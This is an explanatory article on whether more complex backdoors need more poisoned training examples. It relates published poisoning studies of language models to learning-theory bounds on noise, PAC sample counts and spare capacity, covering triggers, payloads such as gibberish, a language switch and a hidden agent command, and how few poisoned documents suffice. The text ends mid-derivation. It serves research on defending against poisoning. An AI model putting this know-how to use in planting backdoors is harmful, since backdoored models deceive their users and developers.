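# Does a more complex backdoor need more poisoned training examples?

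## What is counted, and what does "information in a behavior" mean?

A backdoor is a behavior that a machine-learning model shows only when a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input. The trigger can be a rare phrase, a style of writing, or the date in the system settings. Without it the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The target behavior is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. The payload is the resulting output or action, such as nonsense text, a wrong label, or an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give.

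Attackers can plant backdoors through training data. A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, often conversations. Anthropic notes in a plain-language account of its joint study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that anyone can publish web content that ends up in a model's training data. Poisoning means planting examples on purpose to change what the model learns. For a backdoor, the poisoned examples pair the trigger with the payload. The clean data is the rest of the training set, which the attacker did not write.

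Researchers judge the result mainly by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behavior. That figure can mislead on its own, because a model that produces the payload on every input scores 100% without having learned the trigger. Kaneko (2026) stresses this point in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Careful tests therefore also include inputs without the trigger, and sometimes inputs with a near miss, a feature that looks like the trigger but isn't. When the payload is gibberish, there is no right answer to match, so Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text's tokens are on average. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

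### Poison count and poison rate

The size of an attack can be given as a count or a rate. The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned examples. The poison rate is their share of all the training data, measured in examples unless tokens are specified. Textbook notation usually uses the rate. For instance, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes an attacker who poisons a fraction ε = M/N of the data.

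The same count of poisoned examples gives different poisoning rates in training sets of different sizes. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. If 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens go into each training set, they contribute 420,000 tokens to each. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a difference of more than a factor of 20.

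If the rate is held fixed instead, the number of poisoned documents grows with the training set. Earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker with 0.1% of the data, which would be about 7,000 poisoned documents of this length for the small model and about 155,000 for the large one. An attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger training set only if success depended on the rate. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the count, at least for the simple behaviors they tried.

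They had not tested "whether data requirements scale with the complexity of the behaviour to be learned", and wrote that future work might explore it. According to Anthropic, it is also unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors in code or for bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to achieve than gibberish.

"Complexity" in this question can mean at least four different quantities. They are easy to confuse because all of them are measured in bits or can be converted to bits (one bit settles a yes-or-no choice between two equally likely answers).

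### Four measures of complexity

**Description length** is the number of bits in the shortest specification of a behavior. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string and then halts. A very short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print the results of a million coin flips. Changing the programming language changes the length by at most a constant. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so any published value is an upper bound because a shorter program may exist.

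Unlike a string, a behavior covers inputs that nobody has written yet, and a model may show it only most of the time. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to deal with both problems. Given a task, a way to score answers and a target score δ, it defines the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program whose expected score reaches δ.

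**Conditional description length** is the number of bits still needed once the model's existing knowledge comes free. Formally, the program may now read the model's weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The drop from the unconditional figure to this one is the information that the model already contains about the task, and it can be very large. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a program of 3,992 bits, about 500 bytes, to raise the pretrained model Olmo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43 in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. At such short lengths, the best programs were mostly compressed prompts. Nobody could write a translator from scratch in 500 bytes, so the knowledge of French was already in the model's weights.

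**Output entropy** measures how unpredictable the outputs are once the behavior is active. If the behavior produces output x with probability P(x), the entropy is the average of log₂ 1/P(x). A behavior that always produces the same output has 0 bits of entropy, one that chooses evenly between two outputs has 1 bit, and one that chooses evenly among 1,000 has just under 10.

Entropy is a property of a source of outputs, whereas description length can be a property of a single object, and neither determines the other. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that a source that can send only two messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, however complex the messages are; each could be an encyclopedia. The opposite case is a source of uniform random bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the description length of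 data into the length of the best model usable with limited computing power and the surprise that remains given that model. For n uniform random bits, the model's length is a small constant, however large n is, and the remaining surprise is n bits, so the data contains almost nothing to learn.

**The number of independent facts** is the number of items a model must store separately because no rule connects them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, represent a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthday" and a date. They draw the values at random, so knowing one fact doesn't help predict another. Their "bit complexity" is the minimum number of bits needed to encode the whole set. For N facts with D equally likely values each, the values alone take N log₂ D bits, and specifying which names and which values occur requires more.

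A set of separate facts can have the same description length as a single long string, but the two differ in how an attacker can deliver them. One poisoned example can contain an entire 10,000-bit string, and the next example repeats it. If the same 10,000 bits are 1,000 separate facts, an example that states one fact carries about 10 bits and doesn't cover the other 999 facts.

### Sample complexity and VC dimension

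Learning theory defines two quantities, neither of which is a property of a behavior alone. One is sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated probability, for instance at most 5% error in 99 attempts out of 100.

VC dimension is a property of a class of yes-or-no rules from which a learner picks one. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, if the inputs are points on a line and each rule labels points above some cutoff "yes" and points below it "no", the class can give a single point either label. But no cutoff labels the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no", so the VC dimension is 1. Rules that label points "yes" only between two cutoffs can label any two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points "yes", "no", "yes" in order, so their VC dimension is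 2.

Learning a rule takes more examples when the class of possible rules is richer. Kaneko cites the standard bounds, under which the number of examples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to d/ε, where d is the VC dimension and ε here is the error the learner may make. But d is a property of the whole class of rules, and the same rule can belong to many classes. A very simple trigger belongs to some tiny class and also to the class of everything that a seven-billion-parameter network can compute. Kaneko concedes that the bound is loose at the scale of current language models.

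### Four behaviors compared

Four example behaviors show how little the measures agree. The sums below are rough, and they take the list of possible tokens as given.

*Random gibberish.* In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. A uniform choice among 200,000 tokens has about 17.6 bits of entropy, so a passage of 650 tokens, the middle of the range, has about 11,400 bits. But the behavior can be specified in one line, "keep drawing tokens at random." The threshold for a successful attack was also much lower than full randomness, since a perplexity of 50 corresponds to about 5.6 bits per token.

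The information in this behavior is different from the information in the poisoned documents. Any *particular* passage of gibberish takes about 11,400 bits to describe, so 250 of them take about 2.9 million, and a model could in principle store them all. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model retains about specific training examples from what it has learned about the process that generated them. Only the process matters to this attacker, because new gibberish works just as well as the gibberish in the documents.

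Souly and colleagues also tested *a switch from English to German*. A program that writes fluent German from scratch would be enormous, since a plain word list alone takes millions of bits. A model that has already learned German needs little more than the information about which language to use, and choosing among 100 languages takes under 7 bits. The translation result supports this general picture, since 3,992 bits were enough for what looks like a harder task, though with a different model and a different language. The output has the entropy of ordinary German prose, which is far below that of random tokens and presumably close to that of the English the model would otherwise have produced.

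*One fixed string.* Suppose the payload is always the same 20 tokens. Its entropy is zero, but its description length depends on the string. Describing 20 random tokens takes about 350 bits, and a pretrained model doesn't reduce that. A well-known proverb takes far fewer if the model can already recite it. Real attacks often have this form. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the payload is a single fixed command that a software agent issues alongside the one its user asked for.

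*A table of 1,000 arbitrary question-answer pairs* needs about 10,000 bits (1,000 × log₂ 1,000) for its answers if each is drawn uniformly from 1,000 possibilities. If the table must also specify which 1,000 questions it covers, out of a million candidates, that adds roughly as much again. Pretraining hardly lowers the figure because the pairing is arbitrary. The entropy depends on what the guesser already knows. For someone who knows only that the behavior is active, each answer has about 10 bits of entropy, and for someone who hasn't seen the table, its answers together have all 10,000. For someone who has both the table and the question, the answer has zero entropy.

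| Behavior | Description length | Conditional description length | Output entropy | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gibberish | One short instruction | One short instruction | About 17.6 bits per token | 0 |
| English to German | Millions of bits | Perhaps tens of bits, if the model has learned German | That of ordinary German text | 0 new |
| One fixed string, 20 tokens | Up to about 350 bits | About 350 bits if random, far fewer if familiar | 0 | 1 |
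| 1,000 arbitrary pairs | 10,000 to 20,000 bits | About 10,000 bits or more | About 10 bits per answer across questions | 1,000 |

Gibberish has the highest entropy per token and nearly the shortest description. German has the longest description if we don't take the model's own knowledge as given, and almost the shortest if we do. The table has a long description with or without a pretrained model, and its answers are also varied. So "a more complex backdoor" has no definite meaning until someone picks a measure. This also makes experiments harder to interpret. Going from gibberish to German lowers the entropy but raises the unconditional description length, so a similar poison count for both could mean that neither matters or that the two effects cancel.

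Language models have more than enough storage for the answers in the table. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a thoroughly trained model holds about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and Morris and colleagues, who trained models on random strings, estimate a capacity of about 3.6. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, over a million times what those answers need. It is still uncertain how many training examples it takes for a model to store them.

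### The condition and the payload

So far the comparison has covered only what the model produces. A backdoor also includes a condition for when to produce it. This condition is the rule that separates triggered inputs from all others, and it has its own description length.

Kaneko's setup varies only the condition that makes an input a trigger. A "verifier" labels every input as trigger or non-trigger, and the model gives the same response to every trigger. In one experiment, the inputs are lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy condition, an input is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. Specifying that position takes 4 bits. Under the hard condition, the 16 numbers are multiplied by 16 secret weights and the products are added up. The input is a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 is at least 512. Specifying the weights takes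 160 bits. With 10,000 triggered examples, four language models told triggers from non-triggers on fresh inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy condition. Under the hard condition, their accuracy was 50% or 51%, about what guessing would give.

The hard rule belongs to a family whose members look almost unrelated to one another on random inputs, so training by small corrections gets very little signal that it is moving toward the right one. A rule can therefore be out of reach for the training method even when its specification is short. This one takes 160 bits, while the answers in the table above take about 10,000. Kaneko's other experiment is less extreme. Its trigger is a set of strings that must all appear together, and the number of examples needed rose as the set grew from one string to ten, with the payload unchanged.

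A model can also learn the payload without learning the condition that should trigger it. In *SilentCall*, the model should issue the command only when the system date has reached a chosen year. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that had acquired the backdoor issued the command on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

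Clean data can supply part of the specification. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of this effect. A small set of poisoned examples may fail to produce a backdoor when a model trains on them alone, but the same set can produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples that have the same task and format. The researchers' explanation, based on a toy model, is that poisoned examples alone leave it ambiguous which feature is the trigger, and the clean examples resolve the ambiguity. Two attacks with equally long payloads may therefore need different numbers of poisoned examples just because the clean data around one of them does more to identify its trigger.

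## Why did classical theory measure poisoning as a fraction of the data?

Learning theorists were already studying corrupted training data in 1985. A rate was the natural measure because the sources of corruption they had in mind would spoil some share of the examples, however many the learner collected. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, mention a teacher who sometimes gives a wrong answer, unreliable communication equipment and hardware faults. Collecting more examples usually reduces a learner's mistakes, so theorists wanted to know which rates of corruption no amount of data can overcome.

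### Malicious noise

Leslie Valiant proposed the basic model, malicious noise, and Kearns and Li worked out its limits. A learner receives labeled examples and must find a yes-or-no rule. Each example is clean with probability 1 − β, meaning its input comes from the ordinary distribution and its label is correct. With probability β, the poison rate, an adversary supplies any input and label. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner succeeds if, for every possible distribution, its rule has a high probability of being wrong on less than a share ε of clean inputs.

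Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches ε/(1+ε). The proof works by making two different worlds produce the same data. Suppose two candidate rules disagree about a single input, which makes up a share ε of the clean data, and agree about everything else. Rule A labels the disputed input "yes" and rule B labels it "no". If A is correct, the learner sees the input with a "yes" in a share (1−β)ε of all examples, because only 1−β of the examples are clean. The adversary spends its whole share β on the same input with a "no". If B is correct, the adversary does the reverse. The two worlds look identical when the true and false labels are equally common:

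$$(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon = \beta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon = \beta(1+\varepsilon) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error of 10%, the critical rate is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Out of 1,100 examples, 1,000 are then clean, and 100 of those show the disputed input with its true label. The 100 poisoned examples show it with the false label. A sample a million times larger would have the same tie in it. Whichever rule the learner picks, it is wrong on 10% of inputs in one of the two worlds. At a higher poison rate, the adversary can simply behave honestly part of the time and bring the tie back. (Kearns and Li's own proof uses four inputs instead of one, because their learner asks for "yes" and "no" examples separately and must keep its error low on each kind. The algebra is the same.)

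Solving for ε instead gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee, β/(1−β). At small poison rates this is almost exactly β, so if 1% of the data is poisoned, the limit is about 1% error. Blanc (2026) notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a learner can reach this limit just by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

A learner that may answer at random can toss a fair coin whenever the disputed input comes up, so that it is wrong on only ε/2 of inputs in either world. Blanc proves that the best achievable error for randomized rules is half of β/(1−β). Kearns and Li's remark that all their results extend to randomized rules therefore doesn't hold for this one with the same constant. The factor of two will matter little below.

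A richer class of rules, as measured by its VC dimension, increases the amount of data the learner needs near this limit but doesn't change the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, when the poison rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension.

Kearns and Li did find a case where richness lowers the tolerable rate. If the learner sees only "yes" examples, the rate must stay below ε/(t−1), where t can be at least as large as the VC dimension. In their argument, there are t unusual inputs and t candidate rules, each of which excludes a different input. Clean examples show the t−1 inputs that belong, each in a share (1−β)ε/(t−1) of the data. If the adversary shows the excluded input equally often, the learner can't tell which of the t inputs is excluded. With t = 101 and a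 target error of 10%, a poison rate of 0.1% is enough, because the adversary has to imitate only one small piece of the distribution.

### Nasty noise and targeted poisoning

Under malicious noise, the adversary can add misleading examples but can't choose which clean examples to remove. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) lets it do both. The adversary reads the entire clean sample, then replaces a fraction of about β, choosing the examples it most wants to remove.

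The error a fixed rule can guarantee then rises to about 2β. Suppose two rules disagree on a share 2β of the data. The adversary flips half of the labels there, which uses up its budget of β and leaves "yes" and "no" equally common. With 1,000 examples and a poison rate of 5%, the rules disagree on 100 examples and the adversary flips 50 of them. Bshouty and colleagues also showed that a learner can achieve any error above 2β with enough examples, if its class of rules has a finite VC dimension. For randomized rules, Blanc gives the best error as 3β/2, or β if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed.

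Publishing new web pages is closer to malicious noise, while editing existing pages is closer to nasty noise. The two differ by about a factor of two for fixed rules. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), the poison rate is essentially a lower bound on the achievable error in both models.

Targeted poisoning makes a much larger difference. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) study an adversary who knows the test input in advance and tailors the poison to it, such as someone who wants one particular loan application approved. The learner doesn't know which input the adversary is targeting. Error now means the share of test inputs on which such an adversary could force a mistake. When some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to d × β, the VC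 dimension times the poison rate.

A rough sketch explains the factor. Suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, so the labels of the other inputs give no information about the label of any one. Suppose also that each input makes up a share β of the clean data. An adversary who doesn't know the test input has enough budget to corrupt the evidence about roughly one of the d inputs, while an adversary who knows it can spend that whole budget on the test input. All d inputs are therefore vulnerable to the second adversary, and together they make up dβ of the distribution.

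Hanneke and colleagues match this with an algorithm that splits the n training examples into about 7βn groups, trains a separate rule on each group and takes a majority vote. Replacing βn examples can corrupt at most about a seventh of the rules. But each rule is trained on only about 1/(7β) examples, and a rule trained on m examples has an error of roughly d/m, so each rule's error is roughly 7dβ. Using more groups would make the vote harder to overturn, but each rule would have fewer examples to learn from and therefore a higher error.

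In all these models, a fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harmless as the training set grows. If k stays at 250, β shrinks toward zero, and so do β/(1−β), 2β and dβ for any fixed d. Under these models, it therefore seems impossible for a near-constant number of poisoned examples to be enough at every training set size.

### What the bounds average over

These errors are averages over ordinary inputs, so they can be low even when the learner fails completely on rare ones. Kearns and Li acknowledge that learners in general may "ignore" very unlikely inputs, because mistakes on them add negligible error.

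Experimenters also measured poisoning as a fraction of the data when they studied indiscriminate poisoning, where the attacker just wants the model to do worse. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) caps the number of poisoned examples at a fraction of the clean data and calls an attack effective if the test error rises by more than that fraction. At 3%, the best attacks on a linear classifier raised its error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits and by more than 30 on a set of Enron emails, about ten times the poison ratio. The Enron result is consistent with the theory, because the theory's guarantees are for the best possible learner on data that some available rule fits, and an ordinary training procedure can do far worse.

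Targeted poisoning is also measured by an average over the ordinary distribution, because the test input still comes from that distribution even though the adversary sees it before picking the poison. Backdoors break this assumption. Hanneke and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as combining poisoning with a second attack at test time, when the attacker puts the trigger into the input. The attack success rate is then an average over triggered inputs only, and these may make up almost none of the ordinary distribution.

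A model's average error on ordinary inputs can stay very low even when its attack success rate is 100%. Souly and colleagues backdoored a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, or 1.6 in a million. If that is the poison rate, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is 1.6 mistakes per million ordinary inputs under malicious noise and 3.2 under nasty noise. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary input out of ten million, a model that misbehaves on every triggered input makes only 0.1 extra mistakes per million, a sixteenth of the malicious-noise limit. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary text, the backdoor adds nothing to the average error.

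The targeted bound doesn't rule out the attack either. Ignoring constants, dβ passes 100% once the VC dimension d exceeds about 625,000. The class of rules that a network with 13 billion parameters can compute presumably has a far larger VC dimension, in which case the bound excludes nothing.

These figures depend on treating a share of tokens as a share of examples. The theory counts independent examples with yes-or-no labels, whereas a corpus consists of documents whose many tokens depend on one another, and the model has to predict every token. If each document counts as one example, the poison rate depends on how long the clean documents are. The rate stays at 1.6 in a million if clean documents are as long on average as the poisoned ones, but falls to about 0.8 in a million if they are half as long, because there are then twice as many of them. With either unit, next-token prediction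 differs from the problem that Kearns and Li analyzed, so the comparison is useful for orders of magnitude at most.

### The poisoned share among triggered examples

A model deciding what to do after a rare trigger has little to go on except the training examples that contain it. What should matter, then, is the share of poison among those examples. Let the clean corpus contain N documents, and let a share q of them contain the trigger. The attacker adds k documents, all with the trigger. Then

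$$\text{poison rate overall} = \frac{k}{k+N}, \qquad \text{poisoned share among triggered documents} = \frac{k}{k+qN}$$

Adding clean data always lowers the first quantity. But if the trigger never occurs in clean text, q is zero and the second quantity is 100%, however large the corpus is. The clean documents outnumber the poisoned ones by hundreds of thousands to one, but none of them shows what should follow the trigger.

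The malicious-noise limit leads to the same place. Its error floor, β/(1−β), equals k/N for this attacker. Failure on every triggered input adds q to the average error. Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{k}{N} = q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = qN$$

The attacker needs one poisoned document for each clean document that contains the trigger, so true and false evidence are again tied, but only among documents with the trigger. The classical limit requires the number of poisoned documents to grow with the number of clean documents that contradict the backdoor, not with the size of the corpus as such.

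The table shows this calculation for 250 poisoned documents in the smallest and largest of the training sets that Souly and colleagues matched to model size. If clean documents are assumed to be as long as poisoned ones, these sets contain about 7.1 million documents for the 600-million-parameter model and 155 million for the 13-billion-parameter one. The trigger frequencies are hypothetical.

| Clean documents containing the trigger | Number in the small corpus | Poisoned share of triggered documents | Number in the large corpus | Poisoned share of triggered documents |
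|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | About 1 | Over 99% | About 15 | 94% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 7 | 97% | About 155 | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 71 | 78% | About 1,550 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 710 | 26% | About 15,500 | 2% |

The larger corpus makes almost no difference when the trigger is very rare, but when the trigger appears in one document out of 10,000, the same 250 poisoned documents go from a substantial minority of the documents containing it to a tiny fraction.

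The prediction is that for a trigger with clean frequency q, the required count should grow in proportion to q times the size of the corpus. It can't be the whole story, since it gives a count of zero when q is zero, and a model surely needs some examples to learn a behavior that nothing contradicts. A fuller version would be

$$k \approx k_0 + c\,qN$$

where k₀ is the number of examples needed to teach the behavior without any competition and c depends on how the model weighs conflicting evidence. If the model always gives the more common response, c is about 1. If it reproduces the frequencies in its training data, as next-token prediction encourages, it shows the backdoor on a share k/(k+qN) of triggered inputs, and a 90% success rate takes nine poisoned documents for every clean one. The count is proportional to qN in both cases. None of this determines k₀, which is where the complexity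 of the behavior would most plausibly come in.

Counting only the clean documents that contain the exact trigger may also understate how much clean data competes with the poisoned examples. A phrase that never occurs in clean text can still be made of common words, and clean texts with similar phrases may at first affect how the model responds to it. The amount of competition depends on how much the clean data overlaps with the trigger in the model's internal representations.

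Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove a result in which this kind of overlap appears explicitly. In the simplest case, the learner trains a linear classifier on n clean examples, each a list of numbers treated as an arrow of length at most R. The attacker adds a single poisoned example, an arrow of length r in a random direction. The overlap τ is a cap on how closely any clean example lines up with that direction, in either sense (formally, on the size of the cosine of the angle). The attack works if

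$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

where C is a training setting that controls how strongly the classifier responds to its examples. The condition is equivalent to Cr² > 1 + CnτRr. The left side is the poisoned example's push in its own favor, and the last term on the right is the most that all the clean examples together can push back. If τ is zero, the clean examples can't push back, and r only has to exceed 1/√C, for any n. If τ is above zero, the required strength grows roughly with nτ, much as the count above grows with qN.

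This attack relies on making one poisoned example stronger, whereas the argument about triggers concerns adding more examples. The attacker can make the single poisoned vector as long as necessary and also adds a scaled copy of it to the input at test time. An attacker can't do this when the poison is a web page and the trigger is a short phrase. Still, the theorem covers a case that earlier guarantees did not, since bounds that scale with the inverse of the poison rate are not very informative about one example in a large data set.

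The argument also depends on one model learning from all the triggered examples together. The voting algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues instead trains many models on separate parts of the corpus and has them vote. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, it would train about 1,750 models. At most 250 of these would be trained on a poisoned document. If the other 1,500 agreed on the normal response, they would outvote the rest even on a triggered input. The drawback is that each model would have only about 150 million of the 260 billion tokens to train on.

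Souly and colleagues tested the prediction for rare triggers, provided that their trigger was absent or nearly absent from the clean text. The near-constant number of poisoned documents they needed fits a negligible q. To test the prediction for more common triggers, researchers could choose triggers that occur in clean text at several known frequencies, train on corpora of different sizes and find the smallest number of poisoned documents that works in each case. For a trigger that occurs in one of every 10,000 clean documents, the number of competing clean documents rises from about 710 to about 15,500 between the two corpora in the table. If 250 poisoned documents worked equally well in both, the explanation by triggered share would be wrong.

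## Does learning theory predict that more bits need more poisoned examples?

In the formula k ≈ k₀ + cqN, k₀ is the number of poisoned examples a model needs to learn a behavior when no clean document contradicts it. Learning theory gives an upper bound on k₀, which is a number of examples that is always enough, and a lower bound, which is a number that every attack needs. For a behavior of 1,000 bits, the standard upper bound is about 7,000 examples, while the lower bound can be a single document. The bounds are so far apart because the same number of bits can reach a model in very different ways.

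### How many random examples are always enough?

Suppose only poisoned examples contain the trigger. A rule assigns an output to every triggered input, and the learner has a list H of candidate rules, one of which is the attacker's. The learner receives m random triggered inputs with the attacker's outputs and picks any rule in H that fits them all. The attacker wants the chosen rule to differ from the attacker's rule on at most a fraction ε of triggered inputs, for an attack success rate of at least 1 − ε.

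A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of triggered inputs fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The list contains at most |H| such rules, so the probability that even one of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). If the attacker accepts a probability δ of failure, it is enough that

$$|H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m} \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

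This is the simplest bound in PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory. Picking one rule out of 2^b takes b bits, and ln(2^b) is about 0.69b. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 100 examples for 10 bits, 724 for 100 bits and 6,962 for 1,000 bits. Each additional bit adds about seven examples.

The derivation shows only that this many examples are enough, not that the poison count must grow with the information in the behavior. It treats every wrong rule as if it failed on barely more than 10% of triggered inputs, but many wrong rules are much easier to eliminate than that. If the payload is always the same string, a rule with the wrong string fails on every triggered input, so the first example eliminates it. For a string of 20 random tokens, or about 350 bits, the bound is 2,456 examples, but this learner needs only one.

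Now suppose the behavior consists of answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, all equally common, for a total of 1,000 bits. A learner guesses right half the time on questions it hasn't seen, so a 90% success rate requires examples of about 80% of the questions. Covering that many takes about 1,600 random examples. The bound is 6,962 examples both for this behavior and for a single string of 1,000 bits, but the string still takes only one example to learn.

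The VC dimension d captures part of this difference. A class needs at least 2^d rules to label d inputs in every possible way, so for yes-or-no rules d can't exceed b, but it can be much smaller. It is 1,000 for the 1,000 questions, but only 1 for cutoffs on a line, however many cutoffs there are. Even with 2^1000 possible cutoffs, fewer than 40 random examples bring the error below 10% with 95% confidence. The worst-case number of random examples grows with d/ε, so additional bits raise it if they are separate answers to separate inputs, but may not if they only make one answer longer or more precise.

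The bound also assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits the training examples, which real training may fail to do. The 160-bit trigger condition in Kaneko's experiment with secret weights has a bound of 1,139 examples, but models trained on 10,000 were still at chance. In Kaneko's other experiment, where several strings must appear together, some runs with nine strings and most with ten missed the target error even with 10,000 examples, the largest number tested. The PAC count therefore doesn't give a reliable lower or upper limit on the number of examples a trained network needs.

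### Does the model have room for a backdoor?

A learner can acquire a backdoor only if some rule available to it is right on clean inputs and wrong on triggered ones. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, build a theory of backdoors in yes-or-no classifiers on this observation. Their central quantity, memorization capacity, is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, none of which occur in clean data, that the learner's available rules can label in every combination while still labeling clean data correctly.

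In one of their examples, the data are points on a line, the class allows up to d label changes along it, and the correct rule makes s changes. Giving one extra point the opposite label from its neighbors takes two changes, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. If d is 5 and s is 1, there is room for two such points. Linear classifiers have spare capacity when the clean data vary in only some of the available directions, because the trigger can use one of the others. But if the clean data fill a solid convex region, a linear classifier that is right on all the clean data is also right at any trigger inside the region, so the capacity is zero.

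If the capacity is at least one, an attacker can put the trigger on random inputs from one class, give them the other class's label and succeed with a number of poisoned examples on the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where d is now the VC dimension of the learner's class. The number of clean examples doesn't appear. Some rule in the class fits the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly, so a learner that minimizes its training errors finds such a rule. The standard bounds then apply to clean inputs and triggered inputs separately.

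Manoj and Blum prove that the attack works if the attacker draws at least this many poisoned examples, but they don't prove that fewer would fail. They do prove that some capacity is necessary, since without any, no number of poisoned examples achieves the attack they define. They write the count with the symbol Ω, which usually marks a lower bound, and later readers have sometimes taken it for a minimum. Peinemann and colleagues describe it as the number of poisoned examples "required" and add that it can be a very large constant, although elsewhere in the same paper they write, correctly, that a constant number is needed at most. Their own theorem, in which one strong example is enough to backdoor a linear classifier, also shows that the count isn't a minimum for every attack.

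For a language model, the formula is too loose to be useful. If d equaled the number of parameters in a 13-billion-parameter model, a 90% success rate would require about 130 billion poisoned examples, ignoring constants. That is over 800 times the number of documents in the whole training set, whereas Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned examples.

The formula also gives the same count for every behavior, because d is a property of the whole class. Manoj and Blum come closest to varying the payload by letting the attacker install several triggers at once, each with its own target label. With r triggers, the payload contains r bits and the capacity must be at least r. The attacker draws a separate set of examples for each trigger, so the total grows at least in proportion to r. That total is again sufficient rather than necessary. If the attacker only cared about the average success rate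 across triggers, the same argument would let them spread a single set of the original size over all the triggers.

Spare capacity depends on how the developer trains the model as well as on the class of rules. Regularization, a penalty on complicated rules during training, can remove it. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers to tell two kinds of image apart, with 1,500 training images for each pair. They gradually raised the weight of the poisoned images from zero to that of the clean ones. In a toy version, a strongly regularized classifier learned the backdoor only at full weight, while a less regularized one learned it at a low weight. On the real images, they found settings that kept accuracy on clean images high while the backdoor remained ineffective. They argue that fitting the backdoor requires a considerably more complex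 decision function, which strong regularization prevents.

The payload in these experiments was always a class label, so they can't show how many poisoned examples a longer payload would need. They do suggest that counting the bits in a trigger can be misleading. Cinà and colleagues used a random 3 × 3 pixel patch on handwritten digits and enlarged it to 8 × 8 on color photographs to strengthen the attack. The larger patch has about seven times as many pixels to specify, but a classifier can pick it up more easily.

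### How much can one document carry?

A simple counting argument gives a lower bound. Suppose an attacker wants to be able to install any one of 2^b behaviors in a model with the same clean data and the same training procedure. Two different behaviors can't come from the same poison, because identical training data and identical random choices during training produce identical models. The attacker therefore needs at least 2^b different sets of poison. If a document can take any of 2^c forms, it carries c bits, and k documents allow at most 2^(kc) sets. Therefore

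$$2^{kc} \ge 2^b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{b}{c}$$

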